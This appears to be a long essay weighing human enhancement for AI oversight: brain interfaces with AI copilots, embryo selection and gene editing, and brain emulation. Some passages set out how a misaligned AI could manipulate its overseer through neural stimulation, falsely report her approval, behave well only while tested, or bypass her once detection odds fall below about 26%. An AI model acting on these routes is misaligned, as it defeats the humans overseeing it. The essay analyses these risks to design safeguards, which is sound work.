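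He could rate them because he knew what he had meant to say. An overseer could check a decoded command in the same way if the interface showed it to her and waited for her to confirm it. This takes time, and a company that bought the interface for its speed may be tempted to remove the delay. The confirmation also has to use a channel that the AI doesn't interpret in the same way, or the model that misread her command could misread her answer.

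Errors may also occur when they would do the most harm. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, when fatigue, a change of medication or worn electrodes alter the signals, a decoder can assign high confidence to an output the user never intended. A tired overseer's commands could therefore become less clear towards the end of a long shift, just as her attention declined.

Some researchers want the AI to do more than interpret. In *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024), Meunier, Žák and colleagues propose interfaces in which the user gives only a high-level intention and an AI agent works out the details. They designed these partly for people with cognitive impairments, who often can't use ordinary brain-computer interfaces. This could greatly help someone who can't otherwise hold a conversation. But an overseer may need to check the details, since "deal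 with this invoice" could mean paying it, querying it or reporting a fraud.

### How much an AI copilot contributes

An experiment published in 2025 by Johannes Lee and colleagues gives some idea of how much an AI can add to a weak brain signal. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the set-up. Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded electrical activity through the scalp, and a decoder turned the recordings into movements. An AI copilot used a camera to observe the decoded movements, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it.

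In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions on a table. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that with the copilot, the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast on average, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. He couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot, but with it he succeeded 93% of the time, taking about six and a half minutes to move the four blocks.

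These figures give a rough measure of the copilot's contribution. For every 10 targets the paralysed participant hit without help, he would hit 39 in the same time with it, so about three quarters of his assisted hits would be additional. In the arm task, all of his successes depended on the copilot. But the figures don't measure what share of the decisions the copilot made, because a person can choose which block to move and still need help to grasp it.

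To separate choosing a target from reaching it, researchers could give the copilot a meaningless signal and count how often it still reached the right target. With eight equally likely targets, it should pick the right one about one time in eight. If it did much better, the targets would be predictable without the person. The improvement over the meaningless-signal rate when the person is connected would show how much their brain signal contributes to the choice.

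Copilots work well partly because many everyday actions follow predictable patterns, as Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* points out. Someone who moves an arm towards a cup probably means to pick it up. Oversight is the opposite, because the overseer's job exists for the few occasions when she does something unusual.

*A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes shared control in brain-controlled machines as a trade-off between the user's autonomy and actions the machine takes based on its own sensors. At the lowest level, the machine only tells the user what it has sensed, and at the highest it acts semi-autonomously. More automation can get better results than direct brain control, but *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users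 preferred more control. Users don't always have to choose between control and performance, though. PsyPost's *Brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload* reports a study of healthy adults in which full automation was the most efficient, but shared control was more reliable when the brain signals were noisy, because it also used accurate eye-tracking.

People may not notice how much the machine is doing. In 2015, Evans, Gale and colleagues tested this in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. Participants controlled movement on a display with their brain activity, and the researchers sometimes changed the movement it showed. A mismatch between the decoded signal and the display usually made people feel less in control. But when the change corrected poor performance, they could feel more in control, even as the mismatch grew.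 They seem to have judged largely by whether the result looked right.

A 1999 experiment found something similar without a brain interface. Psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a chosen object. When the real participant had heard the object's name just before, they tended to rate the stop as more intentional on their part. A copilot that acts on what its user is probably already thinking would create much the same conditions.

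Neither experiment involved a modern AI copilot or a decision with serious consequences, and a small shift in how intentional something felt doesn't mean people can never tell whether they intended it. Still, an overseer's feeling that she made a decision is weak evidence that she did. It would be safer to record the decoded signal and the copilot's changes separately, so an auditor could see how often the final command differed from the one the signal alone would have produced.

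### Reading from the brain and writing to it

All of these systems read from the brain. Devices that write to it, for example with electrical pulses, change the activity of neurons and create a different kind of risk. Erler and Müller mention military proposals for both kinds of device. Steering a swarm of drones by thought needs only reading, while dulling a soldier's pain or regulating fear would require writing. Merge Labs may eventually do both, since Shapiro told Core Memory that ultrasound could change brain activity as well as detect it.

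A misaligned AI that could write to its overseer's brain by stimulating it wouldn't need to persuade her of anything. It could make a suspicious plan feel less alarming without giving her any claim to examine. niplav argues that people have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, since other humans have always tried it, but that the brain has no comparable defence against interference with its neurons. Limiting the connection to a few bits and a small region might not be enough, because the brain isn't neatly divided into independent parts.

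Medical devices already change mood, though in a much simpler way. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that some adaptive stimulators for depression monitor brain activity and adjust mood-related circuits in real time. The essay claims there is no practical obstacle to going from this to "nudging" a person's behaviour. That seems premature if nudging means implanting a specific belief, which would require far more knowledge of how the brain stores beliefs. But an overseer who felt slightly calmer or more trusting than she should might approve a bad plan without holding any new belief about it.

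The simplest protection is a read-only device. niplav accepts that this would prevent direct takeover, although the AI could still learn more quickly how its user's mind works. An AI that knew her psychology well might also manipulate her through whatever she looked at, including the tools she used to inspect the AI, but that danger exists with an ordinary screen too.

A read-only device also leaves the path from the brain to the machine unprotected. If the AI she oversees decodes her commands, then even without influencing her, it can wrongly report that she approved. It might be dishonest, or it might have learned to expect approval, like the model in the payment example. In either case, the bank would receive the wrong command even though she had made the right decision.

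This is a reason to use a separate decoder, preferably a small one that does nothing else. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that the implant or a nearby device decode the signals locally and send out only the resulting command. An attacker who broke into the connection would then get a few commands instead of a recording of someone's brain. The essay also suggests limiting commercial decoders to brain areas that produce movement and speech unless the patient consents to more. Someone trying to move or speak is at least trying to produce an output, so a stray thought is less likely to be treated as a command.

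Separate, local decoders also have drawbacks. A small decoder that has no information about the context will make more mistakes with noisy signals, which is why developers want a more capable AI in that role. Local hardware also needs software updates, and whoever writes the updates can change what the decoder does. For devices that stimulate the brain, the essay recommends fixed limits on the voltage, frequency and pulse width that the software may set, and a complete record of earlier versions so that doctors can go back to one that worked. An overseer's decoder could have similar records.

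An auditor could test such a decoder fairly easily. At random moments, the interface could ask the bookkeeper to give a particular command on a dummy payment, and the auditor could count how often the decoder produced that command. The test would need to include many commands to reject a payment, since a decoder that always approved would pass a test that matched her normal work. It would also have to look like real work to the decoder, because a dishonest system that recognised the test could behave well until it ended.

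### Why a system might bypass the person it is joined to

niplav's argument about removing a merged human, which the case for Neuralink also has to answer, doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. Suppose a system has a plan that is worth 100 points to it if nobody interferes, and the overseer stops such plans 30% of the time. On average it gets 70 points by leaving her in place. If it can bypass her for certain at a cost of five points, it gets 95. A system that cares only about its score will bypass her.

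Bypassing her is less attractive if someone might notice. Suppose the system gets nothing if it is caught. If others catch half of its attempts, bypassing her is worth only 47.5 points on average, so the system does better by accepting her decisions. In this example, bypassing her stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 26%. That threshold would rise if she stopped more plans, so a stricter overseer would give the system a stronger reason to bypass her.

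The argument assumes that the system has a goal the human would obstruct, and that it can foresee the obstruction and act to prevent it. niplav also assumes that the system is a maximiser, meaning that it tries to achieve its goal as fully as possible. A system that settles for a good enough result, or that values being open to correction, might leave her alone. Nobody has shown that every advanced AI will be a maximiser, or how to guarantee that one won't be, and niplav calls the exact formulation of a non-maximiser an open problem.

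Whether the system has reason to remove the person also depends on what she contributes. niplav distinguishes several ways to join a human and an AI. If she can simply overwrite the AI's decisions, she is an obstacle, and the argument applies in full. If she does the long-term planning and the AI carries out only short-term steps, removing her would leave the system unable to plan, at least until it learned to. This is perhaps the most promising kind of merge for keeping humans in control, but it is also one of the least competitive, since every plan would have to wait for a human.

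In another version, the AI shows her possible outcomes, her brain signals how desirable each one is, and the AI pursues those with the highest ratings. Because the AI needs her ratings, it has a reason to keep her connected. But if its goal is the rating itself, it also has a reason to change how she rates things, and write access to her brain would make this much easier. She might then be safe and satisfied but control nothing. niplav also doubts that the brain contains a clean set of ultimate values, separate from its plans and habits, that an AI could use directly.

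### Whether a partly human mind is in control

Some advocates of a merge might object that after a full merge the AI is part of the person, not something separate for the person to oversee, so whatever the combined mind decides is a human decision. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known version of this view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that people would extend their brains with non-biological intelligence, which would eventually do most of their thinking. He nonetheless considers the result human, because it would grow out of human civilisation and continue it.

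Kurzweil's forecast makes it hard to rely on the biological part to keep control. Suppose the two parts start with equal capacity, and the non-biological part doubles every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years, the brain provides less than a thousandth of the total capacity. A small part can still direct a large one if the whole is built to respond to it, as a ship is to its rudder, so the brain's share alone doesn't determine who is in control. Control also depends on whether the combined mind changes course when the biological part objects, and being partly human doesn't guarantee that it will.

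Kurzweil could answer that the two parts wouldn't be rivals, because the person would identify with both. The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether the same person would still exist. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines a view she attributes to Kurzweil and others, that a person is essentially a pattern and survives as long as that pattern continues. But radical enhancement changes the pattern, and its advocates don't explain how much change a person can survive. Someone who merges with AI to keep up might therefore cease to exist and leave behind a more intelligent successor with their memories.

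People usually reply that the change could be gradual. People survive the slow replacement of the matter in their bodies, and a person of 60 may think very differently from the same person at 10. But this doesn't settle Schneider's question, because many small changes can add up to a large one, and nobody agrees on when the original person would cease to exist. She recommends humility about such questions, which is sensible when an operation is irreversible.

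For everyone else, whether the successor is the same person matters less than whether it still has fitting intentions and can act on them. If the bookkeeper's successor were a different person but just as honest, the firm's payments would be just as safe. If she survived the merge but the AI part now decided what she wanted, her signature would still be on every payment, but the firm couldn't tell from it whether she had chosen to sign.

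## Genetically enhanced researchers

In the cases so far, the enhanced person watches an AI system that is already running, or joins it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that enhancement could help people keep pace with AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they instead propose that researchers somewhat more able than Einstein solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. The researchers would not supervise the finished system, which would have acceptable aims from the day someone switched it on if their work succeeded.

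The main objection to implants does not apply to this plan. The objection is that doubling an overseer's ability helps her keep up for only a fixed amount of time, because the system she oversees keeps improving. A researcher works on a problem that doesn't get harder, and she can spend a month on one step of an argument. But she has that month only if nobody builds a superintelligence in the meantime, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that frontier AI development must be halted first.

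### Knowing when a solution is wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is fundamentally unsolvable, but they worry that today's researchers would be bad at telling whether they had solved it. They compare this with alchemy. Nuclear physics can turn lead into gold, and knowing how to do that ought to feel different from merely believing you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. In most fields, an experiment eventually corrects such a mistake, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it. They also think asking an AI to solve the problem wouldn't help, because an AI able to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answer.

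As evidence that people can do better, they cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone observed that clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond him might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident in new fields.

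A made-up example shows how demanding this is. Suppose researchers have 1,000 proposals for aligning a superintelligence, of which ten would work. One researcher accepts nine of the ten good proposals and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so only one in twelve of the proposals she accepts would work. To raise that to nine in ten, she would have to accept just one bad proposal instead of 99, while still accepting nine good ones.

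It isn't obvious that higher intelligence has this effect. Isaac Newton, one of the most able people of his century, spent years on alchemy. Einstein spent much of his last three decades on a unified field theory that didn't work. Chemists stopped fooling themselves mainly by running better experiments and sharing the results. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Newton and Einstein were below the level they have in mind. That is true, but then nobody has ever been at that level, so the claim has no example to support it.

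Ordinary people could test part of the claim by asking an enhanced researcher to predict which of many ideas will work, then running the experiments. If she endorsed 300 ideas and all of them worked, her true error rate would probably be below 1%. But she might not be as accurate about a superintelligence, which nobody can safely test in the same way.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already use one kind of genetic enhancement. It adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory:

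1. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
2. Software computes a polygenic score for each embryo. It counts the genetic variants that go with a trait, here higher results on intelligence tests, and weights each by the strength of the link.
3. The parents have the clinic transfer the embryo with the highest score.

The average gain, compared with picking one of the same embryos at random, is

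expected gain in IQ points = *E*(*n*) × *r* × 15/√2

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between score and ability, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √2 accounts for the resemblance between siblings. Only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so the standard deviation among siblings is smaller by a factor of √2.

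For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is about 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance (*r*² = 0.10), *r* is 0.316 and the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, or about 5 points. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from real genomes, using a score that explained only 4.3% of the variance. They found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and about 2.5 from five, the usual number in an IVF cycle.

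A genetic score used to choose embryos has to predict differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that were common in well-off families or ethnic groups. Such a score can predict well across the population but fail to distinguish between embryos from the same parents. Researchers check for this by comparing pairs of adult siblings.

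The highest recent figure from such a check comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), written by employees of Herasight, a company that offers embryo selection. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in polygenic score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. Using 0.355 for *r* gives 5.8 points from ten embryos. But the test has only 13 questions, and people who retake it often get a different result. After correcting for this noise and adding a smaller sample of American children, the company estimates 0.448, which gives 7.3 points.

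The correction is reasonable in principle, since a child inherits ability and not luck on the day of a test. But the 7.3 points are still a company claim. The authors hold equity in Herasight and kept the details of the score secret for commercial reasons. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included those details, and the editor acknowledged in a note that nobody can independently verify the accuracy figures without them.

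A sceptical blog post, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points. It relies on a large sibling study in which common variants explained 14% of differences in IQ. Herasight's uncorrected figure is just below that maximum and its corrected figure is above it, so much of the disagreement may be about how to treat a noisy test. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a higher maximum of about 9 points.

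More embryos help less and less:

| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain if *r*² = 0.10 | Gain on Herasight's corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 15.4 |

These figures assume that the top-scoring embryo becomes a child, but that embryo often dies in storage or fails to implant. Gwern modelled such losses in two groups of IVF patients, using a 2016 score that would add about 3 points with ten embryos if none were lost. With losses included, the estimated gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

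The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, average parents use a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ to choose the best of ten embryos. Even if the parents' abilities and the score together captured all genetic influence, the child's IQ could plausibly be from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100. The researchers also looked at 28 large families with adult children. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

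A small gain in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. If every child in a population gained 7.3 points this way, more than three times as many would have an IQ above 145. That could benefit science over a generation, but it would produce more people like today's best researchers, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want people who surpass them.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

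Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, surveys stronger methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants many people to be seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He thinks changing the genome before birth is "the way that will work."

Repeated selection gets around the limit on what one family's embryos can offer. Researchers would turn cells into eggs and sperm, make embryos, and pick the ones with the best scores. They would then turn cells from those embryos into new eggs and sperm, without implanting the embryos, and start again. If each round added five IQ points and the gains accumulated, ten rounds would add 50. Benson-Tilsen gets the same total from the accuracy of current scores. They explain more than 12% of the variance in ability, so their correlation with ability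 (*r*) is at least a third. An embryo whose score is ten standard deviations above average should then have an expected ability at least 3.3 standard deviations above average, or 50 IQ points. His target of seven standard deviations in ability needs a score 21 standard deviations above average, or about 16 if Herasight's corrected accuracy is right.

The main obstacle is giving laboratory-grown cells the right chemical marks on their DNA. These marks help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need the right ones for an embryo to develop normally. Benson-Tilsen says that scientists don't fully understand which marks are right or how to give them to a cell.

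Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Gwern estimates the benefit by multiplying the number of edits by the effect of each and by the probability that the edited variant causes the effect. That probability may be as low as 10%, because many variants in a score are only neighbours of the causal ones. At that probability, five safe edits worth 0.2 points each would gain 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 points. If all five variants were causal, the gain would still be only one point. Embryo selection doesn't have this problem, because a neighbouring variant predicts almost as well as the causal one.

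Editing therefore needs hundreds of accurate changes. A commenter in *what does lesswrong ea think of human intelligence* thinks edits in the low hundreds, made in a single cell, could produce someone smarter than any human who has ever lived. At 0.2 points each, 200 correct edits would add 40 points, a large gain but not enough to take an average person past Einstein. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

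In adults, the same edits would have to reach billions of brain cells. Benson-Tilsen points out that the edits would miss many cells, the editing tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. His optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations. But adult editing would have a big advantage for control. Nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up, and the person could consent and would already have a record of how she treats others.

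| Method | State in humans | Rough gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | on sale | 5 to 7 points from ten embryos |
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos made from stem cells | egg-making works in mice, not yet in humans | 8 to 15 points from 100 to 1,000 embryos |
| Repeated selection | not possible yet | 50 points or more, in theory |
| Editing embryos | births after edits to a single gene, none for intelligence | 0.1 to 1 point from five edits |
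| Editing adult brains | no use for intelligence | at most 30 to 45 points |

Live Science (2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus among the companies that offer embryo selection with polygenic scores. A recent review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, notes that professional societies consider the method unready for clinics. Another, *Foretelling the Future*, calls it experimental and says that most of the data come from models. This is because the oldest of these children is about six, as Gwern dates the first birth after selection on several traits to the middle of 2020.

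### Why very large gains are extrapolation

Among eight billion people, the expected number who are at least seven standard deviations above average is about 0.01. Geneticists have therefore never studied anyone like the people Benson-Tilsen wants to create. They have measured how the score relates to ability among ordinary people and would have to assume that the relationship stays linear that far above average.

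A slight bend in the relationship between score and ability would make a large difference at extreme scores. Suppose that the gain in ability, in standard deviations, is really 0.448 times the score minus 0.01 times the score squared. For someone two standard deviations up, the bend lowers ability by 0.04 standard deviations, or 0.6 IQ points, a reduction that a study of a few thousand people could easily miss. For someone 15.6 standard deviations up, it lowers ability by 2.4 standard deviations, so the gain would be 4.6 instead of the predicted seven.

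The score might also stop working, because it relies partly on variants that people usually inherit together with the causal ones, and each new generation separates some of these pairs. Repeated selection might fit a dozen generations into a year, and researchers could measure the remaining accuracy only once the resulting children were old enough to test. Herasight trained its score on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, so strong selection might also favor variants that raise results on such tests without making anyone better at research.

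Evolution gives another reason for caution. If a simple change to the brain could raise intelligence without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Benson-Tilsen accepts this but lists exceptions. For instance, a brain that used more energy was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but the extra energy use hardly matters now. He also chose seven standard deviations partly because going further would add unnecessary risk.

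Gains within the human range are much more plausible than gains beyond it. In a November 2025 essay that is mostly critical of the plan, Beren Millidge writes that some genomes must be able to produce people as smart as the smartest in history, since some already have. He thinks millions of such people would change the world almost as much as advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares need people slightly smarter than that, and nobody knows whether the relationship between genes and intelligence is still linear at that level.

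### How long it would take

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and deploy it widely, then at least 20 for the children to grow up. They would need some years after that to solve problems such as alignment, so he estimates roughly 40 to 50 years in total. He calls ten years a long timeline for AI.

He assumes artificial wombs and calculates that a trillion dollars a year, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for ten million enhanced children at $100,000 each. A research institute needs far fewer. At the same price, 1,000 children would cost $100 million, and surrogate mothers could carry them, so the programme wouldn't have to wait for artificial wombs.

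Gwern estimates more than ten years for repeated selection, so ten years is optimistic for a small programme. The first two rows of the table start at the end of 2026 and allow a year for IVF and pregnancy, then 20 to 25 years for growing up and training. The last row uses Millidge's own figures.

| Route | Method ready | First adult researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | now | about 2047 to 2052 |
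| Repeated selection after ten years of research | about 2036 | about 2057 to 2062 |
| Millidge's large programme | about 2040 to 2055 | about 2060 to 2075 |

The quickest route gives the smallest gain. The later stages would also be hard to shorten, since even prodigies rarely make major contributions before their twenties. Editing adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has a way to deliver the edits.

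Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful, and thinks humanity probably has some decades before advanced AI arrives. A former researcher in the field who commented on his overview disagrees, and doubts there is time for even one generation. In *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a commenter makes the same objection to another post about human enhancement, but also describes the reply that bringing the project forward by ten years still reduces the risk, even if the whole project takes 40 or 50 years.

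The reply makes sense if nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose the chance of its arrival is 3% each year. A 45-year project would then finish before dangerous AI arrives about 25% of the time, and a 35-year project about 34% of the time, so even the faster project would be too late in about two cases out of three. If dangerous AI is almost certain within 15 years, the ten years saved make practically no difference. The case for genetic enhancement depends heavily on how long people can hold AI back, and only slightly on how good the biology is.

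### Whether the researchers would be trustworthy

Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem, because their brains would have essentially the same structure as everyone else's and they would have the same emotions. An AI trained to sound friendly may be very different inside, but a modestly smarter human probably isn't. The researchers also wouldn't have to stay sane while turning into something millions of times larger. They would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence whose aims are stable and good.

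They accept that a weaker problem remains, since any group of people can have bad incentives, and this matters much more when the group's task is to create a superintelligence. They think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

Millidge thinks that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI. People want status, pleasure and power, and power tends to corrupt even those who begin with good intentions. Intelligent sociopaths can plan elaborate betrayals and hide them for years. He then compares what developers can do with an AI and with a person:

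- Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning without its knowing. Brain scans reveal far less, and a person always notices the scanner.
- If an AI turns out badly, developers can go back to an earlier version and train it differently. Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state.
- An AI that behaves well can do millions of jobs as identical copies. Each human is different, so each one might go wrong in a new way.
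- Developers choose what an AI learns from. A child finds other sources, and often learns the opposite of what adults teach.

Experiments are also slower. Finding out how a genetic change affects character could take 20 years, and creating babies for that purpose would be unethical. Even if researchers detected a problem, they would have few acceptable remedies. Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of the enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over.

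He is right that people are hard to inspect. His argument is strongest against the large programme he describes, because society would quickly come to depend on tens of millions of people far outside the normal range, with no earlier generation to learn from. He concedes that the first children would give ten to twenty years' warning.

The argument is much weaker against a small group of modestly enhanced researchers. People have long lived with geniuses and have laws, rivals and colleagues to keep them in check. Some of Millidge's comparisons also favour the researchers, since a person can't be copied onto thousands of computers and has to eat and sleep. His claim that developers "completely understand" their AI systems is also overstated. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR had to work out from the agents' messages what they had probably been trying to do.

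Millidge also denies that humans have special access to human values. He thinks people learn their morals mostly through language and culture, and that language models already understand them well. But knowing what people value isn't the same as caring about it, and Yudkowsky and Soares are relying on enhanced people to care. Millidge's better point is that values change. People in most past societies would have found many of today's values appalling, so a shared brain structure doesn't guarantee that enhanced people would keep the values of those who created them.

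Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards suit some methods better than others. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. The institute could wait until the children were adults and then hire the kindest, but the others would be just as intelligent and free to work elsewhere. Going slowly would also mean letting each generation grow up before making the next a little smarter, so each step would take at least 20 years. With adults, the institute could pick people with a good record and stop at the first sign of trouble, though enhancing an adult's brain might itself change their character.

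Parents or institutes might also try to select for good character. The Infinitesimal cites a study in which common variants explained an average of only 6% of the differences in children's behaviour. If a score for kindness captured all of that 6% and worked equally well between siblings, choosing the kindest-scoring of ten embryos would raise kindness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but would leave no selection for intelligence. Giving two unrelated scores equal weight reduces the gain in each by about 30%, so Herasight's 7.3 points would become 5.2.

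### Intelligence, wisdom and power

The formula measures gains in IQ, but the task also needs wisdom, meaning good judgement about what is worth doing, how far to trust oneself and how much other people's interests should count. Benson-Tilsen lists wisdom and judgement among the abilities he wants to improve, along with memory and speed, and regards IQ as an imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving. IQ may be sufficient for that, but it is much less clear that it is a good proxy for the ability to decide which problems to solve. A very intelligent researcher could find a reliable way to give a superintelligence any aim she chose, and then choose a bad one.

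She might also decide not to work on alignment. An embryo can't consent to a career, and an institute that forced its children into one wouldn't deserve their loyalty or anyone else's trust. If only one in ten chose the field, the programme would need ten times as many children. Some of the rest might work for AI companies and bring superintelligence closer. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Benson-Tilsen asks whether human enhancement would increase or decrease the existential risk from AI. He believes it would decrease the risk, but he invites counterarguments and says he might talk himself out of the work.

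One advantage of a small group is that every member can be carefully chosen. If one enhanced person in a thousand were dangerous, a team of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including one, while the ten million children a year in Millidge's calculation would include 10,000. But the large population would contain millions of equally able people who could oppose the dangerous ones. In the small team, a few members who agreed with each other might face no effective opposition.

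Access to the technology would also be unequal. Gwern predicts that if only IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. Herasight reports that its score keeps only 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the second figure is very uncertain. A programme that relied on the score would work best for families of European ancestry, and the people who decided what a superintelligence should value might come disproportionately from one part of humanity.

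Even a fair-minded team would create a new capability gap between its members and everyone else. Suppose the team announces that it has solved alignment. Ordinary scientists may be unable to tell whether the solution works, or whether the superintelligence would serve humanity or only the team. Outsiders would then have the same problem with the team that overseers have with advanced AI, because they couldn't evaluate people more capable than themselves.

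Governments could narrow this gap by requiring the team to break its argument into steps that ordinary experts can follow. A second enhanced team, with different funders, could earn rewards for finding mistakes in the first team's work, but that would help less if both teams stood to gain power from the same conclusion. Governments could also refuse to build anything that only the enhanced researchers understand, though they might then turn down a solution that worked.

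## Brain emulations as overseers

Genetically enhanced researchers would need about twenty years to grow up, and their neurons would fire no faster than anyone else's. A brain emulation would begin as a copy of an adult mind and think as fast as its computer could run it, whereas other enhancements might make an overseer somewhat quicker. People could also copy an emulation, pause it or restore it to an earlier state.

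In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon gives some reasons to want emulations before other kinds of advanced AI. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose suitable candidates and design institutions that give emulations good incentives. Many fast copies could then monitor later, less humanlike systems. *First human upload as AI Nanny* suggests using an emulated person as part of a worldwide guard against dangerous AI. The guard would have to stay below superintelligence, or the original control problem would return.

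### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces only what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. An overseer's job is to deal with unusual cases, which is where an imitation is most likely to fail.

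The 2008 roadmap covers four main steps, which have changed little since:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Map the connections.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it signals to other neurons. People correct the software's mistakes.
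3. **Infer how the cells behave.** Researchers estimate how strong each synapse is, when each neuron fires, and how experience changes both.
4. **Simulate.** A computer updates every neuron in small time steps, while a virtual or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a team can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. The team needs a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This makes emulation more feasible, but it also means that people could run an emulated overseer without being able to tell from her circuits what she was thinking.

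The third step is probably the hardest. Suppose a simulated neuron loses 10% of its charge at each time step, gains a fixed amount from an incoming signal, and fires when the charge reaches 1. If each signal adds 0.11, the neuron fires after 23 steps. If each signal adds 0.09, the charge levels off at 0.9 and the neuron never fires, even though the wiring diagram is the same.

Learning is even harder to reproduce. Most demonstrations leave synapses fixed, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay whose author made many of its rough estimates with an AI model's help. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so extra thinking time would help it little. To find the rules of learning, researchers want to watch the same synapses change over days, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy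 the tissue. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulated person might change as if she were taking a drug every day.

### From a fly's brain to a human one

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Human brain has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | whole nervous system, about ten times | 285 million times as many |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the brain | whole brain | 618,000 times as many |
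| Mouse | 70 million | a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 1,200 times as many |
| Human | 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | – |

The fly map, which the FlyWire Consortium completed in October 2024, has more than 50 million connections. The mouse map, published in 2025, covers about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues note that software detected those synapses and that people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

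Brain maps are improving much faster than recordings of living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the worm cover about half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to learn from small animals how brain structure determines behaviour, then apply what they learn to a human brain map.

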